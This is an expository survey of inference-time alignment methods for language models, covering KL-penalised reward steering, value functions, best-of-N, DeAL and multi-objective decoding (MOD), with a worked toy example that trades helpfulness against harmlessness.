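# Serving several user preferences at once when steering a language model during decoding

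## How a reward steers a language model while it writes

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special end token. This process is called decoding. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

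A model that has only learned to predict text produces bad continuations as well as good ones, because people wrote both. Developers usually correct this with further training, which is expensive and has to be repeated if they change their definition of a good answer. Alignment is the general name for making a model's behaviour fit what people want. Inference-time alignment leaves the model's parameters alone and raises the odds, during decoding, of tokens that lead to better responses. The model that supplies the original odds is called the base model, or reference model.

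The current approach comes from a few decoders from 2023 and 2024, each designed around one reward, a number for how good a response is. Later researchers have largely kept the method. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts from the same objective and solution, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, still describe the typical method as optimising a single score. A user may want an answer that is helpful, harmless and brief, and these qualities conflict. How well a decoder can serve that user depends on how it handles one reward, so the single-reward case comes first.

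### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It is often a copy of a language model with one extra layer on top. To create its training data, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, because they are bad at scoring responses consistently. The network then learns to give the preferred responses higher scores.

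The usual link between picks and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version for language models. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

The probability that people pick one answer over the other depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they pick it about 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under this formula.

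Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so preference data can't determine which score should be zero. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, developers often choose the zero point by convention, for instance by shifting the average reward to zero. This is harmless when scores are only used to compare answers to the same prompt, but less so when someone wants to set a minimum score. Annotators' choices are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

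### Reward minus a penalty

In the invented example used throughout, a user sends a risky prompt, such as "How do I open a locked car without the key?" The base model has only three possible responses, all equally likely. One reward model scores them for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

| Response | Base probability | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
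| B, refusal | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| C, guarded answer | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Suppose for now that helpfulness is the only reward. Giving A every time would earn the highest average reward, but tuning a real model for reward alone causes problems. Korbak and colleagues show that such a model ends up putting all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on a few tied ones. A flawed reward model makes matters worse, but this collapse happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because maximizing average reward does not favor variety. Rafailov and colleagues raise a second worry. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a language model that drifts far from the base model produces text unlike that data.

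Hence the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a new distribution π from the base distribution is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y) / base(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The goal becomes to maximise

λ × (average reward under π) − KL(π, base),

where λ (lambda) sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. Many papers put a coefficient β on the penalty instead, which comes to the same thing with β = 1/λ.

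This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Put the formula into the definition of KL divergence and rearrange, and the goal turns out to equal log Z minus the divergence of π from the formula's distribution. Log Z does not depend on π. The remaining term is smallest, at zero, when π is exactly that distribution.

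In the example with λ = 5, A gets the factor exp(5) ≈ 148.4, C gets exp(2.25) ≈ 9.5 and B gets exp(0) = 1. Dividing by the total gives A about 93%, C 6% and B 1%. This split scores 3.97 on the objective, compared with 2.42 for leaving the base model alone and 3.90 for always giving A. Moving the remaining probability to A would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the reward. At λ = 1 the split is more even, at 51% for A, 30% for C and 19% for B. At λ = 0 the base model's probabilities don't change.

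Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(λr) is the evidence, and the new distribution is the posterior. This reading separates two possible problems. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward leaves out something people care about, or the procedure for sampling from the target can be poor. People often conflate these problems when they argue about inference-time alignment, although the remedies have little in common.

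Sampling is hard because Z, which has only three terms when there are three responses, is a sum over every text the model could write when the model is real. One way to avoid this sum is to draw some complete responses and choose among them. The other is to steer one token at a time, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary.

### Scoring a response that is not finished

Steering token by token is difficult because the reward applies to the complete response, but the decoder must choose each token before the response is finished. It therefore needs a value function, which estimates the reward that the finished response will earn.

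Suppose that in the example A and C both open with "You", while B opens with "Sorry". The base model gives "You" a probability of two thirds. There are several ways in the literature to judge how good "You" is before anything follows it, and they lead to different decoders.

The simplest way to score an unfinished response is to give it to the reward model as if it were complete. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) does this. At each step, the decoder takes the k tokens that the base model finds most likely, attaches each in turn to the text so far and has the reward model score the result. It then adds w times that reward to the base model's score for the token. One version keeps the token with the highest total, and another samples among the candidates. With w = 0, the method is ordinary decoding. It needs no training beyond that of the reward model, and k can be small (10 in the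 main runs), so the extra computation is manageable. Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suspect that a large w favours tokens that score well immediately over those that lead to a good complete response.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) supports that suspicion with a proof that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give fragments any score. The training data compare only finished answers, so a network can fit them perfectly by scoring finished answers correctly and every fragment 0. Steering with that network would change nothing until the last token. In the example, "You" and "Sorry" would both score 0, and the user would get a refusal one time in three, just as without steering. Real reward models are usually less extreme, since a network tends to give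 similar scores to similar texts. But the theorem shows that the training objective is not the reason when fragment scores are sensible.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments. They cut both answers in each ranked pair to the same length and label the winning answer's opening as the better one. This makes the scores for fragments meaningful, but the researchers acknowledge that the resulting decoder no longer matches the solution of any single KL-penalised problem over complete responses.

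Another approach is to train a scorer to predict, from an unfinished text, what the finished text will be like. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) did this for yes-or-no attributes such as formality or metre. Yang and Klein took finished texts with known labels, cut each one at every possible point, and trained a small classifier to predict the label of the whole text from the part before the cut. In one experiment, the decoder had to complete a rhyming couplet whose second line rhymed with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables "clear" was already a plausible next word, but the decoder wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

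Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, a paper first posted in October 2023, carried this over to rewards and tied it to the KL-penalised objective. They define the value of a partial response as the average final reward if the base model writes the rest. "You" leads to A or C with equal chance, so its value is (1 + 0.45)/2 = 0.725, and "Sorry" has value 0. Their rule for the next token has the shape of the formula for complete responses:

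new probability of token z = base probability of z × exp(λ × value of the text with z added) / normaliser.

The scorer that supplies the values can be trained in two ways. In the first, which follows Yang and Klein, the base model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. In the second, the scorer learns to make the value of each prefix equal the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, with the value of a complete response set to its true reward. The second method can use responses that the base model didn't write, but training still requires the base model's probabilities.

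Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, object that Controlled Decoding values each token as if the base model would finish the response without steering, when in fact steering continues. A better estimate would have a well-aligned model finish the response, but that model is what the decoder is trying to imitate, so it is not available. They instead use one of the many fine-tuned models that are free to download, ideally one tuned for the reward in question. For each of k candidate tokens (10 in their experiments), this model completes the response and the reward model scores the finished text. If the fine-tuned model was tuned for a different reward, the method reweights each completion by how much more or less likely it would be under a model tuned for the right one. The fine-tuned model also supplies the starting probabilities that the values then adjust.

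In the example, a model already tuned for helpfulness at λ = 5 would follow "You" with A 94% of the time, which raises the value of "You" from 0.725 to about 0.97. Reproducing the 93–6–1 split exactly requires a "soft" average instead of either number. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives its general form as the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(λ × reward), divided by λ. As λ increases, the soft average moves from the plain average toward the best achievable reward. For "You" it is 0.874, and with this value the token-by-token rule gives refusals the correct probability of 0.6%, compared with 1.3% when it uses Controlled Decoding's 0.725.

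So the objection is right in principle. The damage is slight in this toy case but could be larger over hundreds of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues do not claim to solve the problem for complete responses. Their theorem covers an objective posed one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than one for the whole response. The experimental case against them is also weaker than it looks, because Chakraborty and colleagues had no code for Controlled Decoding and compared their own method with an approximation that had no trained scorer.

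These methods differ in the computation they need at least as much as in accuracy. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) summarize the trade-off in *GenARM*: ARGS scores fragments inaccurately, Controlled Decoding requires a separately trained value function, and Transfer Q* has to write out a full response for every candidate token. For a 200-token answer with 10 candidates at each step, Transfer Q* would have to generate about 2,000 completions.

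### Whole responses, single tokens and blocks

Best-of-N doesn't use a value function. It draws N complete responses from the base model, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probability of returning a given response is exactly the probability that all N draws score no higher than it, minus the probability that all N score strictly lower. In the example, with helpfulness as the reward and N = 7, best-of-N returns A 94% of the time, C just under 6% and B less than 0.1%, close to what the exponential formula gives at λ = 5.

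The two rules differ, however, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. If C's helpfulness rose from 0.45 to 0.95, the exponential formula would raise its share from 6% to 44%, since C would then be nearly as good as A. Best-of-N would still return A 94% of the time.

Best-of-N also limits drift from the base model, since Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from that model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had taken this bound to be the exact value, but the true divergence can be far smaller. In the example, it never exceeds log 3, about 1.1, however large N becomes, because selection can do no more than make A certain.

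Best-of-N is limited to responses the base model happens to write. If one response in a thousand is good, 16 draws will include a good one less than 2% of the time. The user also sees nothing until all N responses are complete. Even so, best-of-N remains a standard point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline alongside ARGS.

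The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding selects among blocks of tokens, which are longer than single tokens but usually shorter than whole responses. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the trained scorer rates them, and the decoder keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. The user can see the first words after M tokens. If M is the length of the whole response, this is best-of-N using the trained scorer. When blocks are shorter, selection happens many times per response, so even a small K has a large effect.

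Mudgal and colleagues found that best-of-N and blockwise selection usually achieved more reward than token-by-token sampling for the same divergence, and that longer blocks did better than shorter ones, even though only token-by-token sampling has a theorem behind it and aims at the exact solution. A likely reason is error in the value function. Scoring a finished response takes only the reward model, but scoring a long block requires a forecast of the shorter remainder, and scoring one token requires a forecast of nearly the whole response. Chittepu and colleagues similarly treat a score calibrated on complete responses as sound for best-of-N but as a heuristic inside a token-level decoder, because an exact next-token rule would require summing over all possible continuations.

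### Two criteria instead of one

Steering by helpfulness at λ = 5 raises average helpfulness in the example from 0.48 to 0.96. It also lowers average harmlessness from 0.48 to 0.03, which the objective does not penalize. Steering by harmlessness alone has the opposite effect, and the model returns the refusal 93% of the time.

The simplest fix is to give each criterion a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one. The weighted sum multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A scores 0.70, C scores 0.45 and B scores 0.30. At λ = 5, the exponential formula gives A 70%, C 20% and B 10%. Because the weighted sum is a single number per response, every decoder described above can use it as the reward. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, combined a helpfulness-and-harmlessness score with one for length.

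Weights express a user's preference among outcomes, but some outcomes aren't worth considering whatever the user prefers. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, so from any point on it, improving one criterion means worsening another. If the example also included a rambling half-answer D that scored 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, C would dominate it, and no sensible user would choose D over C. None of the single responses A, B and C dominates another, so all three lie on the front.

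The front can differ depending on whether it compares individual responses or a model's average scores. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria, which beats C, although no user receives an answer that scores 0.5 on both. Someone who judges a decoder by its averages will therefore rule out C, even though someone judging a single answer may well want it. Whether any choice of weights would make C the most likely response is a separate question.

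## What a decoder with one reward can and cannot express

A common complaint about the decoders described so far is that they let a user name only one criterion. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) says that best-of-N, ARGS, Controlled Decoding, Transfer Q* and a search method called DeAL "can only meet one user preference at a time". This claim helps to motivate the paper's own decoder, which maximises one criterion while keeping the others above minimum scores.

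The claim that a decoder with one reward cannot express several preferences could mean at least three things. It could mean that the software accepts only one reward, so a user who cares about two criteria cannot supply the second. It could also mean that finding the most helpful answer and the most harmless answer doesn't tell a developer which answer does reasonably well on both. Or it could mean that someone merges several criteria into one reward in advance, so every user gets that person's trade-off.

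The wording best fits the single-slot reading, under which the claim is wrong. The other two readings are partly true, but they support less than the sentence suggests.

### Putting several criteria into one slot

A weighted sum gives one number per response, so a one-reward decoder can use it unchanged. Best-of-N, for instance, keeps the response with the highest weighted sum. The user can change the weights between prompts without retraining.

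A decoder with one reward can also use a reward that isn't a sum of the scores. In the locked car example, A is the full answer (helpfulness 1, harmlessness 0), B is the refusal (0 and 1) and C is the guarded answer (0.45 on both). Suppose a user wants the most helpful answer whose harmlessness is at least 0.4. The reward can then be the helpfulness score for responses that meet this minimum and −10 for those that don't, which gives A −10, B 0 and C 0.45. At λ = 5, the exponential formula returns C about 90% of the time.

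Chehade and colleagues' method also combines the criteria into a single sum. At each token, it computes a weight for every criterion from the thresholds, adds up the weighted values, and uses the total in the same exponential rule as a one-reward decoder.

A value function is trained for a particular reward, and a new weighting makes a new reward. Controlled Decoding can still handle new weightings without retraining because its values are plain averages, and the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. In the example, the value of "You" is 0.725 for helpfulness and 0.225 for harmlessness. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 combine these into 0.575, which equals the average of the merged scores of A and C, 0.70 and 0.45. A developer can therefore train one scorer per criterion and let the user combine them.

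This shortcut works for sums but not for the rule with the cut-off at 0.4. The decoder can't determine from an average harmlessness of 0.225 whether half of the continuations pass the test or none do.

The shortcut also fails for the soft average, the version of the value that reproduces the ideal distribution exactly. At λ = 5, the soft average for "You" is 0.874 on helpfulness and 0.331 on harmlessness. Their weighted sum is 0.711, but the soft average of the merged reward is 0.612. The sum is too high because the helpfulness value is computed as if the decoder will mostly go on to write A, and the harmlessness value as if it will mostly go on to write C. With the inflated value, the decoder refuses 6% of the time when it should refuse 9.5% of the time. Adding the plain averages instead makes it refuse too often, 11% of the time. Neither error is large here, and the decoder can still run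 with either.

### Two early experiments with several rewards

Mudgal and colleagues combined rewards in the first version of their Controlled Decoding paper, in October 2023. PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, wrote replies in conversations from Reddit. They already had two scorers from earlier experiments. One predicted how safe the finished reply would be, according to a reward model trained on human comparisons. The other predicted its length, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of tokens divided by 1,024.

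Mudgal and colleagues then used two decoders, best-of-N and the blockwise method with blocks of 32 tokens, to choose among candidate replies either by safety alone or by a weighted sum of safety and length. The experiment needed no new models. The researchers point out that training with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method for tuning a language model, would have had to start from scratch for the combined reward.

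Rewarding length made replies longer with both blockwise selection and best-of-N, though less so with blockwise selection. It also made replies somewhat less safe, as judged by a second, larger reward model that compared each reply with the base model's. Best-of-N made replies about three times as long even when selecting on safety alone, while blockwise selection left length roughly constant. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the safety reward had learned a spurious correlation with length. If so, using a separate reward model for each criterion doesn't guarantee that each model measures only that criterion.

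The experiment is stronger evidence that rewards can be combined than that combining them works well. Length is an unusually easy criterion because software can measure it exactly. The safety scorer was weak. It matched the human ranking on 59% of 500 pairs of replies, compared with 70% for the reward model it had learned from and 50% expected by chance.

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, tried two criteria that are both hard to measure and often conflict. Their decoder treats writing as a search. At each step it takes the base model's most likely next tokens and has a model continue the text a little way from each one. It scores each candidate as

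log-probability of the text so far + λ × reward of the text with its continuation,

and keeps the token with the highest score. The look-ahead spares the reward model from judging a bare fragment, but it makes decoding slower, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A second reward model adds fairly little to that cost, since both models can score the same continuation. Theirs had 125 million parameters each, against about 7 billion for the base model, MPT-7B-instruct.

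The experiment used three reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learned from the harmlessness part, one from the helpfulness part and one from the whole collection. Human annotators then labelled the decoder's responses as harmless or not, or as helpful or not. The prompts came from HH-RLHF's two test sets and from HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious questions.

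| Reward given to DeAL | Harmless (HarmfulQ) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Harmless 1, helpful 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Harmless 0.75, helpful 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| Harmless 0.5, helpful 0.5 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| Harmless 0.25, helpful 0.75 | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| Harmless 0, helpful 1 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| One model trained on both parts | 100% | 67% | 67% |

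(In the paper, the fifth row has a helpfulness weight of 0.50. This looks like a misprint, because the examples in the appendix use 0.75.)

As weight moves from harmlessness to helpfulness, helpfulness rises at every step, while harmlessness either falls or stays the same. On HarmfulQ, harmlessness doesn't change at first, then falls by 34 points when its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked how to buy stolen goods stopped giving harmful answers once harmlessness had half the weight. But 23% of responses to HarmfulQ were still harmful at that setting, so some other prompts must need more weight on harmlessness.

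Nearly every percentage in the paper is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that annotators labelled about 30 responses for each one. A ten-point gap would then be a difference of three responses. Small differences between neighbouring rows may therefore be due to chance, but the change in helpfulness from 23% to 77% is far too large to be explained by chance.

These experiments show that the single-slot reading does not hold for every method on the list. Two of the listed methods, Controlled Decoding and DeAL, had combined criteria more than a year before Chehade and colleagues posted their paper in May 2025. The introduction to the Controlled Decoding paper says that a user can change the importance of each reward by "tuning a simple knob at inference time".

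Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) were not the first to decode towards several objectives at once, although they describe themselves that way in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and Chehade and colleagues credit them with solving the problem. They may have been the first to do it by mixing the predictions of several tuned models, which is the line of work they were extending.

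A fairer complaint is that the papers on the list state their problem for one reward, that those adding a second treat it as an extra, and that they say little about how to make a sum of rewards meaningful. *Swiss-Knife*, a 2026 framework for combining reward models during decoding, raises the difficulty that when developers train reward models independently, the one whose scores vary most dominates the sum whatever its weight. If harmlessness in the car example ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a user who put 70% of the weight on helpfulness would get the refusal almost every time.

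### What the best answer for each criterion leaves out

The argument about information is stronger, and Shi and colleagues prove it with a small example. The example has two rewards, which can stand for helpfulness and harmlessness, and four possible responses. The scores depend on which of two worlds is real.

| Response | World 1 (helpful, harmless) | World 2 (helpful, harmless) |
|---|---|---|
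| y₁ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| y₂ | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| y₄ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a developer tunes one model for each criterion, with no KL penalty. The helpfulness model always returns y₁, since no response scores higher on helpfulness in either world. The harmlessness model always returns y₂ for the same reason.

Suppose a user cares equally about both criteria. With weights of one half each, y₁ and y₂ both score 0, because the good score and the bad one cancel. The best response scores 0.5, and it is y₄ in World 1 but y₃ in World 2. Each tuned model is the same in both worlds, so any procedure that has only those models, the base model and the weights will behave the same way in both and cannot be optimal in both. If it always returns y₄, it scores 0.5 in World 1 and 0 in World 2. If it flips a coin between y₃ and y₄, it averages 0.25 in each world, half the best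 possible score.

No way of combining the models can fix this, because the models don't contain the necessary information. Shi and colleagues turn the example into a theorem, showing that without a suitable penalty, any such procedure can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. For instance, multiplying all the scores in the table by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand.

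The theorem covers only procedures that use the tuned models alone. A decoder that can also call the two reward models can score y₃ and y₄ to find which is better. ARGS, DeAL, Controlled Decoding and best-of-N all have a reward model or a scorer that learned from one, so the example is not evidence against giving them a weighted sum. It is a problem for methods that combine finished models. Shi and colleagues name two such methods, averaging the models' parameters and their own decoder MOD, which mixes the models' next-token predictions.

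Even for those methods, the damage comes from leaving out the KL penalty. With the penalty, a tuned model gives some probability to everything the base model might write, and it is possible to run the exponential formula backwards:

reward of y = (1/λ) × log(tuned probability of y / base probability of y) + a constant.

Take λ = 1 and a base model that gives the four responses equal probability. In World 1, the helpfulness model now returns y₁ 47% of the time, y₄ 29%, y₃ 17% and y₂ 6%. In World 2, the percentages for y₃ and y₄ are swapped. The two worlds therefore no longer produce the same output, and log(29/17) recovers the half-point gap between y₃ and y₄.

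The penalty keeps a tuned model from degenerating. Shi and colleagues show that it also preserves the information a later user needs to find a compromise between preferences, and MOD depends on this.

That information becomes less usable the harder the developer tunes the model. At λ = 20, the helpfulness model in World 1 returns y₄ about once in 22,000 responses and y₃ about once in 485 million. Someone with access to the exact probabilities could still compare them, but samples alone would show almost nothing except y₁. Training is also unlikely to get such small probabilities right, so in practice a heavily tuned model may be nearly as uninformative as one tuned without a penalty.

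### When someone merges the criteria in advance

Once a developer has merged helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, the user can't separate them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the guarded answer C gets 0.45, and so would a response that scored about 0.64 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. A cautious user who would put 80% of the weight on harmlessness needs to tell these responses apart, but can't do so from the merged score. In the car example, the merged reward also ranks A first and the refusal last, the opposite of what that user's own weights would give.

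Preferences are also merged when annotators simply pick the better of two answers, even if nobody writes down weights. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes this point about ordinary preference data, which looks the same whatever people's reasons were. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that puts A's reward 0.41 above B's. The gap would be the same if every annotator leaned slightly towards A, or if 60% always wanted A, a full answer, and 40% always wanted B, a refusal. In the second case, a single reward model gives the minority the wrong ranking, and the data doesn't show that a minority exists. The paper suggests having annotators record why they preferred an answer and whether it broke any constraint.

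A merged reward can still work well. In DeAL's results, the reward model trained on both parts of the data did better than any weighted sum at being harmless and helpful together, scoring 67% on both HH-RLHF tests and 100% on HarmfulQ. The equal-weight sum scored 57%, 48% and 77%. A likely reason is that the joint model learned when each criterion matters. It could favour refusals for malicious questions and full answers for ordinary ones, while a fixed weighted sum still rewards caution when the question is innocent. If so, keeping the criteria separate hurts performance, at least when they are combined in a sum with the same weights for every prompt.

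The joint model's trade-off is fixed once it is trained. Huang and colleagues call this trade-off "an inherent calibration choice", and here the mix of comparisons in the training data determined it. A user who wants more helpfulness than 67% and accepts the risk can get 77% by changing the weights on the separate models. With the joint model, someone would have to assemble a different mix of comparisons and train again.

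The same problem takes more compute to solve when the trade-off is trained into the language model itself. The direct approach is to fine-tune a separate model for each set of weights, using the rewards combined with those weights. If the weights sum to one and vary in steps of a tenth, two criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, need 11 models, three need 66 and five need 1,001. In general, m criteria need "m + 9 choose m − 1" models. The alternative is to tune one model per criterion and combine the models later.

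Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how long this takes for helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model by current standards. Eleven runs, one per weighting, took 101.94 hours on an A100 GPU, while two single-criterion models took 18.53 hours. Both figures come to about 9.3 hours per run, and the table extends them to more criteria assuming that the time per run stays the same.

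| Criteria | Weightings in steps of 0.1 | GPU hours, one model per weighting | GPU hours, one model per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 (measured) | 19 (measured) |
| 3 | 66 | about 610 | about 28 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 9,300 | about 46 |

For five criteria, the full set of weightings would take one processor more than a year, while the single-criterion models would take about two days. Storage grows in the same proportion, since each weighting needs its own copy of the model or of the changed parameters.

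The count is somewhat higher than the practical need. Neighbouring weightings may produce much the same text, and a developer could offer a few settings and let users pick the nearest. Lee and colleagues tested only 13 weightings with three criteria. But a coarse set will fit some users badly, and the developer has to choose it before knowing who the users are.

Fine-tuning can also handle different weightings with a single model that takes the weights in its prompt. Lee and colleagues trained such a model in 8.95 hours, less than the two single-criterion models took together. Retraining for every weighting is therefore the slower way to use fine-tuning, and the time it takes doesn't show that the choice of weighting has to happen in the decoder.

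A one-reward decoder can handle many preference weightings if the scores are combined after training. Best-of-N, for example, can apply a thousand weightings to the same set of drafts, since each new weighting only requires multiplying and adding the scores again. But if a developer trains the reward model or the value function on a reward that already includes the weights, each new weighting requires training again.

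Merging first makes sense when everyone wants the same thing. A company that deploys a customer-service assistant under one policy may know its trade-off in advance, and a single tuned model will then be simpler and cheaper to run than several reward models. Lee and colleagues note that research on multi-objective optimisation has long distinguished this case, where the preference is known, from covering every preference someone might have.

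The original complaint still partly holds for the harder task, because the criteria have to stay separate until the user's trade-off is known. Recent decoders keep them separate until then. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), for example, each objective has its own reward model, which scores the text as it is generated, and the user supplies the weights when decoding starts. Lee and colleagues' model also meets this condition, although it does no steering during decoding, because it was trained with separate rewards under many different weightings and the user states a preference only in the prompt. Once the user has chosen a trade-off, combining the criteria into a single number is no longer a problem, and a decoder built for one reward can use that number.

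## Mixing several tuned models by user weights

The criteria can stay separate until the user chooses if each has its own tuned model and the models are combined during decoding. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this. The models are copies of one base model, each tuned with a KL penalty for a single criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. When a user supplies weights, the decoder runs every model on the text so far and uses the weights to combine their next-token probabilities. It never calls a reward model, because MOD is meant for developers who have the tuned models but not the rewards used to tune them.

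### From models back to rewards

The derivation solves the exponential formula for each tuned model's reward, then applies the formula to the weighted sum of those rewards to get the ideal model.

As before, each reward equals (1/λ) × log(πᵢ(y) / base(y)) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the response, where πᵢ is the model tuned for that reward. Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding gives

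weighted sum for y = (1/λ) × [w₁ log(π₁(y) / base(y)) + w₂ log(π₂(y) / base(y)) + …] + a constant.

The last step puts this sum into the exponential formula as the reward. The λ cancels. So does the base model, because the weights sum to one, and what remains is

new probability of y = π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … / Z.

In the car example at λ = 5, the helpfulness model assigns a probability of 93.4% to the full answer A, 6.0% to the guarded answer C and 0.6% to the refusal B. The harmlessness model swaps the figures for A and B. Raising the helpfulness model's probabilities to the power 0.7 and the harmlessness model's to the power 0.3, then multiplying them for each answer, gives 0.208 for A, 0.060 for C and 0.028 for B. Dividing by their total gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the same split as using the weighted reward directly.

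The cancellation requires every model to have the same λ. If the helpfulness model had λ = 10 and the harmlessness model λ = 5, equal weights would act like weights of two thirds and one third. A developer who combines models from different sources may not know their λ values, so the user's weights may differ from the weights that actually take effect.

### Multiplying and averaging

Suppose two tuned models have to choose among three tokens, and the user weights them equally.

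| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Product rule | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the product rule multiplies the square roots of each token's two probabilities. Token 1 gets √0.6 × √0.1 ≈ 0.245, token 2 gets 0.3 and token 3 gets 0.245, and dividing by the total gives the figures in the table. Token 2 has the highest score as long as Model 1's weight is between about 0.39 and 0.61. Under plain averaging, it doesn't have the highest score at any weight, because one of the other two tokens always has a higher average.

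In software, the product rule is computed as a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Papers therefore often describe MOD as a linear combination of predictions, although it doesn't average the probabilities.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the product and the average in one family of rules. The product favours text to which every model assigns a reasonably high probability, and it rules out any text to which one model assigns zero. The average includes any text that at least one model might write. Averaging over whole responses is equivalent to picking a model at random and letting it answer, so the expected score is the average of the models' scores and can't exceed the best of them. The product doesn't have this limit. When Chan and colleagues combined pairs of models or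 prompts on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries, rules that favour agreement, like the product, consistently beat averaging. Those tasks have right answers that two models can agree on, but models tuned for helpfulness and for harmlessness may have less to agree on.

### From whole responses to one token at a time

The formula applies to complete responses, so Z is impractical to compute. Shi and colleagues avoid Z by searching for a single response instead of sampling from the ideal distribution. They look for the response that is most likely under the base model among all those whose weighted reward reaches some minimum. They prove that the response with the highest product solves this problem for some value of the minimum.

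The proof is by contradiction. Apart from a constant, the product equals the base probability multiplied by a function that rises with the weighted reward. If another response had a higher base probability and at least as high a weighted reward, its product would be higher, so the first response would not have had the highest product.

The user can't set this minimum, which is the weighted reward of the selected response. The theorem therefore shows that no other response is both more likely under the base model and has at least as high a weighted reward, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of quality.

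Finding the response with the highest product would still require searching every possible text. MOD instead picks the token with the highest product at each step. Shi and colleagues expect this to reduce performance only slightly, but they also list the approximation as a limitation.

The car example shows what can go wrong. If the user puts 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the refusal has the highest weighted score, at 0.60, against 0.45 for the guarded answer and 0.40 for the full one. The exact mix would refuse 54% of the time. But the decoder has to choose between "You", which begins both A and C, and "Sorry", which begins B, the refusal.

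| First token | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Product at 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 99.4% | 6.6% | 0.195 |
| "Sorry" | 0.6% | 93.4% | 0.126 |

The token rule picks "You" and then writes the guarded answer. It makes this mistake because it counts the probability both models give to "You" as agreement, although the helpfulness model would nearly always continue with the full answer and the harmlessness model would usually continue with the guarded one.

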